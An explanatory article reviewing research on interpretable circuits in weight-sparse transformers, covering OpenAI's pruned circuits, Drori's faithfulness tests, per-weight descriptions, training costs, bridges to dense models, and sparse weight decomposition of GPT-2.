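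The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and fits in one drawing. Its four main parts (the two neurons, the key with its query, and the value) connect to the whole network through only 41 edges, so they can't have many other functions. At least one node also kept its meaning outside the task. Across the training text, its activation was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose that example by hand and say that not every node is so clear.

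### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

In a second task, the model must close a Python list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One attention head approximates the nesting depth by attending equally to all tokens so far, which averages an "open bracket" signal over the text. A second head then applies a cut-off to this average, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

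Anyone who knows this can work out how to fool the model. The numbers below are invented, with a cut-off of 0.15.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | yes |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray open bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | no |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one | no |

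Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. The second also caused mistakes in the full, unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers predicted the mistake from the circuit, which they had found without using any such mistakes. The dense models may use a similar average, but they could also have trouble with long lists for some other reason.

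This circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. The researchers removed some seemingly redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition. The six channels in their account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

In a third task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. For this circuit, the researchers say only that they believe the model works this way. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits and chose them because they looked simple, so the other 17 may be harder to explain.

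### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

A circuit can do a task well and still misrepresent how the network works, as the two-unit loan network shows. Its unit B equals income, its unit A depends on income and credit history, and its output is 2 × B − A. Suppose a researcher prunes this network using only applicants whose income and credit history are both good or both bad. With A fixed at its average of 3/4, B alone is enough to make the right decision about all of them, so pruning removes A. But for an applicant with good income and bad credit, the pruned circuit approves the loan and the full network refuses it.

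The reverse test would not catch this error. If we fix B at its average of 1/2 and leave A alone, the network refuses the good applicants and approves the bad ones, so B looks both sufficient and necessary. The test shows that the parts in the circuit matter, but it doesn't show that the parts left out are irrelevant.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found similar errors in real models. Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple stories and pruned them for three language tasks. The sparse models' circuits looked readable, and on two of the tasks they were smaller than the dense model's, as OpenAI had reported. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so this partial replication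 doesn't depend on how many edges a dense circuit keeps.

Drori then ran four tests of whether the circuits were faithful. The original task was to choose the right pronoun in sentences like "when leo ran to the beach, he". The first test replaced this with a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but pruning can still find a small circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have, so low loss and small size aren't enough to show that a circuit is faithful.

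Drori also looked at an attention head in a pronoun circuit. In the full model, the last token attends mostly to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining values are large at names and tiny everywhere else, so their average comes mostly from the name. The circuit therefore doesn't show that the full model uses attention to pick out the name.

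In the third test, individual nodes functioned differently before and after pruning. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. In the circuit, another node appeared to detect questions, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

In the last test, which is the closest to the loan example, the model had to complete sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender (the right rule) or the one opposite to the second name's gender (the wrong rule). The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been following the wrong rule. Drori pruned it 100 times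 from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were wrong almost every time on same-gender sentences.

Part of the problem may come from layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the final rescaling enlarges whatever is left. A few nodes that contributed little in the full model can then appear to perform the whole task on their own. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits became much larger. They also handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another, so this isn't a complete fix.

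Drori switched discarded nodes off completely because this gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI fixed them at their averages. Drori now thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter was surprised that switching nodes off gave smaller circuits, because their own experiments had usually shown the opposite, but praised the evidence that nodes change function. Another commenter reported similar problems with a different way of dividing up a model. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. This commenter suggests letting an adversary switch back on whichever combination of discarded nodes damages the circuit most, since a faithful circuit should survive this.

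A third commenter argued by analogy that finding something that works as a screw in a pile of random metal doesn't prove that we can learn nothing from the shape of a real screw. This analogy doesn't address Drori's second and third tests, which compared the circuit directly with the full model and found that they worked differently.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI concede part of this. They describe a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, under which a node outside the circuit should be able to take any of its normal values without changing the result. They say that their circuits do not fully meet this standard, and that in early experiments it was much harder to satisfy than the test with averages. In the loan network, causal scrubbing would reveal the missing unit, because giving A its normal value of 2 makes the pruned circuit refuse a good applicant.

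Drori's results are a good reason not to trust a circuit just because it is small and accurate. They don't overturn the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted how the full model would behave on new inputs, where many of Drori's circuits failed. Drori blames the pruning and considers the results weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. But OpenAI's headline comparison also relies on pruning, so it is still unknown whether sparse models would have much smaller circuits if the search also had to keep those circuits faithful. Drori would like to see attribution graphs tested in the same way and expects them to do better. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that the transcoders used to build these graphs can merge several steps into one.

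### Describing one weight at a time

Sparse models can also be studied without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people could understand a single weight across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote a short Python function describing when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's coding model, the description was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

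To score a description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the description applies. They calculate

recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with the weight active only there) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means that all of the weight's useful effect occurs in the places described. The researchers then keep the weight active only where the description does not apply and call the result the inverse, which should be close to 0. A description's score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if the best of 100 descriptions scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. A description that applied to a random half of the text would fail because it would recover about half of the effect and score about 0.5.

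Descriptions can also fit one sample by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested them on text they had not shown Gemini. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten new samples and counts a weight only if its average score is high enough and reliably above chance. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Original sample | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
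| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the most informative comparison because they learned from the same stories. On the original sample, the sparse model looks less than twice as interpretable as the dense one, but on the robust rate it is about six times as interpretable. Most of the dense models' apparent successes failed on new text.

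The paper's abstract reports a higher range for sparse models, with 12 to 31% of weights having a description that identifies their use. The robust rates are lower partly because a description must succeed across ten new samples. But 12 to 31% doesn't match either of the other columns, and the paper does not explain which test or settings produced it. The settings matter, since using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

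Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if we include the weights that are zero. That is true but not very informative, because about 99% of the weights in OpenAI's model are zero and needed no explanation. Only 15% of the nonzero weights had a robust description, though the share rose to roughly a quarter for the weights that affected the loss most.

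Some of the rest may have a clear use that the descriptions can't express. A Python function can check for a comma, but it can't easily check whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the quotation mark circuit scored −0.98 when the descriptions could use only the current token, because the same mark can open or close a string. When they could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

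Looking at individual weights can show details that a label for a whole neuron hides. For example, one neuron in the coding model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have more specific uses, such as handling numbers with one, two or three digits. But these descriptions only cover when a weight matters. Understanding what the weight contributes, or how it works with others, requires a circuit as well.

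### What sparsity costs

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips do most of their computation in special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second on an Nvidia H100, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered around a matrix, the chip either mostly multiplies by zero or has to use the slower part. Better software could help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as solid blocks.

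Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its loss and its circuits. At a fixed width, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have. They don't expect weight-sparse training to produce a frontier model.

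Leo Gao has written that he considers interpretable pretraining a downside of the method, which his team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. In the forum post announcing the work, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, he describes the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size. Understanding even a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might teach researchers how such systems work in general. Commenting on the Alignment Forum version of the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons. According to the paper, researchers may be able to use AI to interpret very large circuits, or complex behaviour may turn out to have no simple description.

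### Bridges to an existing model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the heavy compute demands of sparse training. One is to find more efficient ways to train interpretable models, and the other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second by training a sparse model together with a set of bridges. Each bridge converts activations at one point in the dense model into activations for the sparse model, and back.

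The sparse model and the bridges have to meet three requirements besides learning to predict text. The converted activations should match the ones they replace. The prediction should stay close to the dense model's when a run starts in the dense model and switches to the sparse one partway through, and also when it starts in the sparse model and switches to the dense one. A four-layer model has eight points where a run could switch, which allows 256 mixtures of sparse and dense parts, so the training covers only mixtures with a single switch.

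A sparse model trained this way is a surrogate for the dense one, but it has to match the dense model's internal activations as well as its outputs. If the match is good, a researcher can find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model.

Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a small four-layer dense model. In the first, they took text with a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark. When they transferred this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. In the second, they changed a node that indicates whether a line began with a word like "while" and so should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

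These results suggest that the bridges find directions in the dense model that have the expected meaning, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one. A bridge is a large learned conversion, so it could find a direction that controls the type of quotation mark even if the dense model stored and used that information quite differently. The method was tested on only two tasks, with nodes chosen by hand, so it's too early to know how often it works.

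Training a sparse model to match every behaviour of a frontier model would still be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest matching only a narrow set of behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which might be enough to support a safety argument about them.

### Sparse circuits without sparse training

A newer method doesn't train a second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and replace a matrix of weights W with the product of two sparse matrices:

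W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The method chooses A and B to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of real activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. Researchers can then rank the units by how much they contribute to a task and fix the rest at their averages, as in other circuit searches.

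Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2. Small errors in each matrix added up, giving a loss of 3.90. They then adjusted the nonzero weights without adding new ones, and the loss fell to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. Their method used 20.6 million tokens of text, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for the sparse training.

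The circuits were about the same size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse model's supposed circuit hardly hurt performance or even improved it, while removing the new method's circuits did hurt performance. Yan and colleagues also replaced a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any weight-sparse model OpenAI trained. For that matrix, the new method needed fewer connections than the transcoders they compared it with.

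This is a large reduction, but it doesn't show that people can now get circuits as clear as OpenAI's clearest with 1% of the resources. About 68% of the weights in these GPT-2 matrices were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, so each GPT-2 unit can have many more connections. Yan and colleagues labelled six important units in a circuit that compares numbers, and four of them seemed to respond to numbers or quantities. They warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or works independently of the others.

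Drori's objection applies here too. The new circuits were tested on held-out examples, but these came from the same kinds of task, and the main tests again fixed the discarded units at their average values. A circuit that followed the wrong pronoun rule could pass such a test if every sentence contained one male and one female name. To rule that out, researchers would have to use the circuit to predict the full model's behavior on a different kind of sentence, as OpenAI did with long lists.
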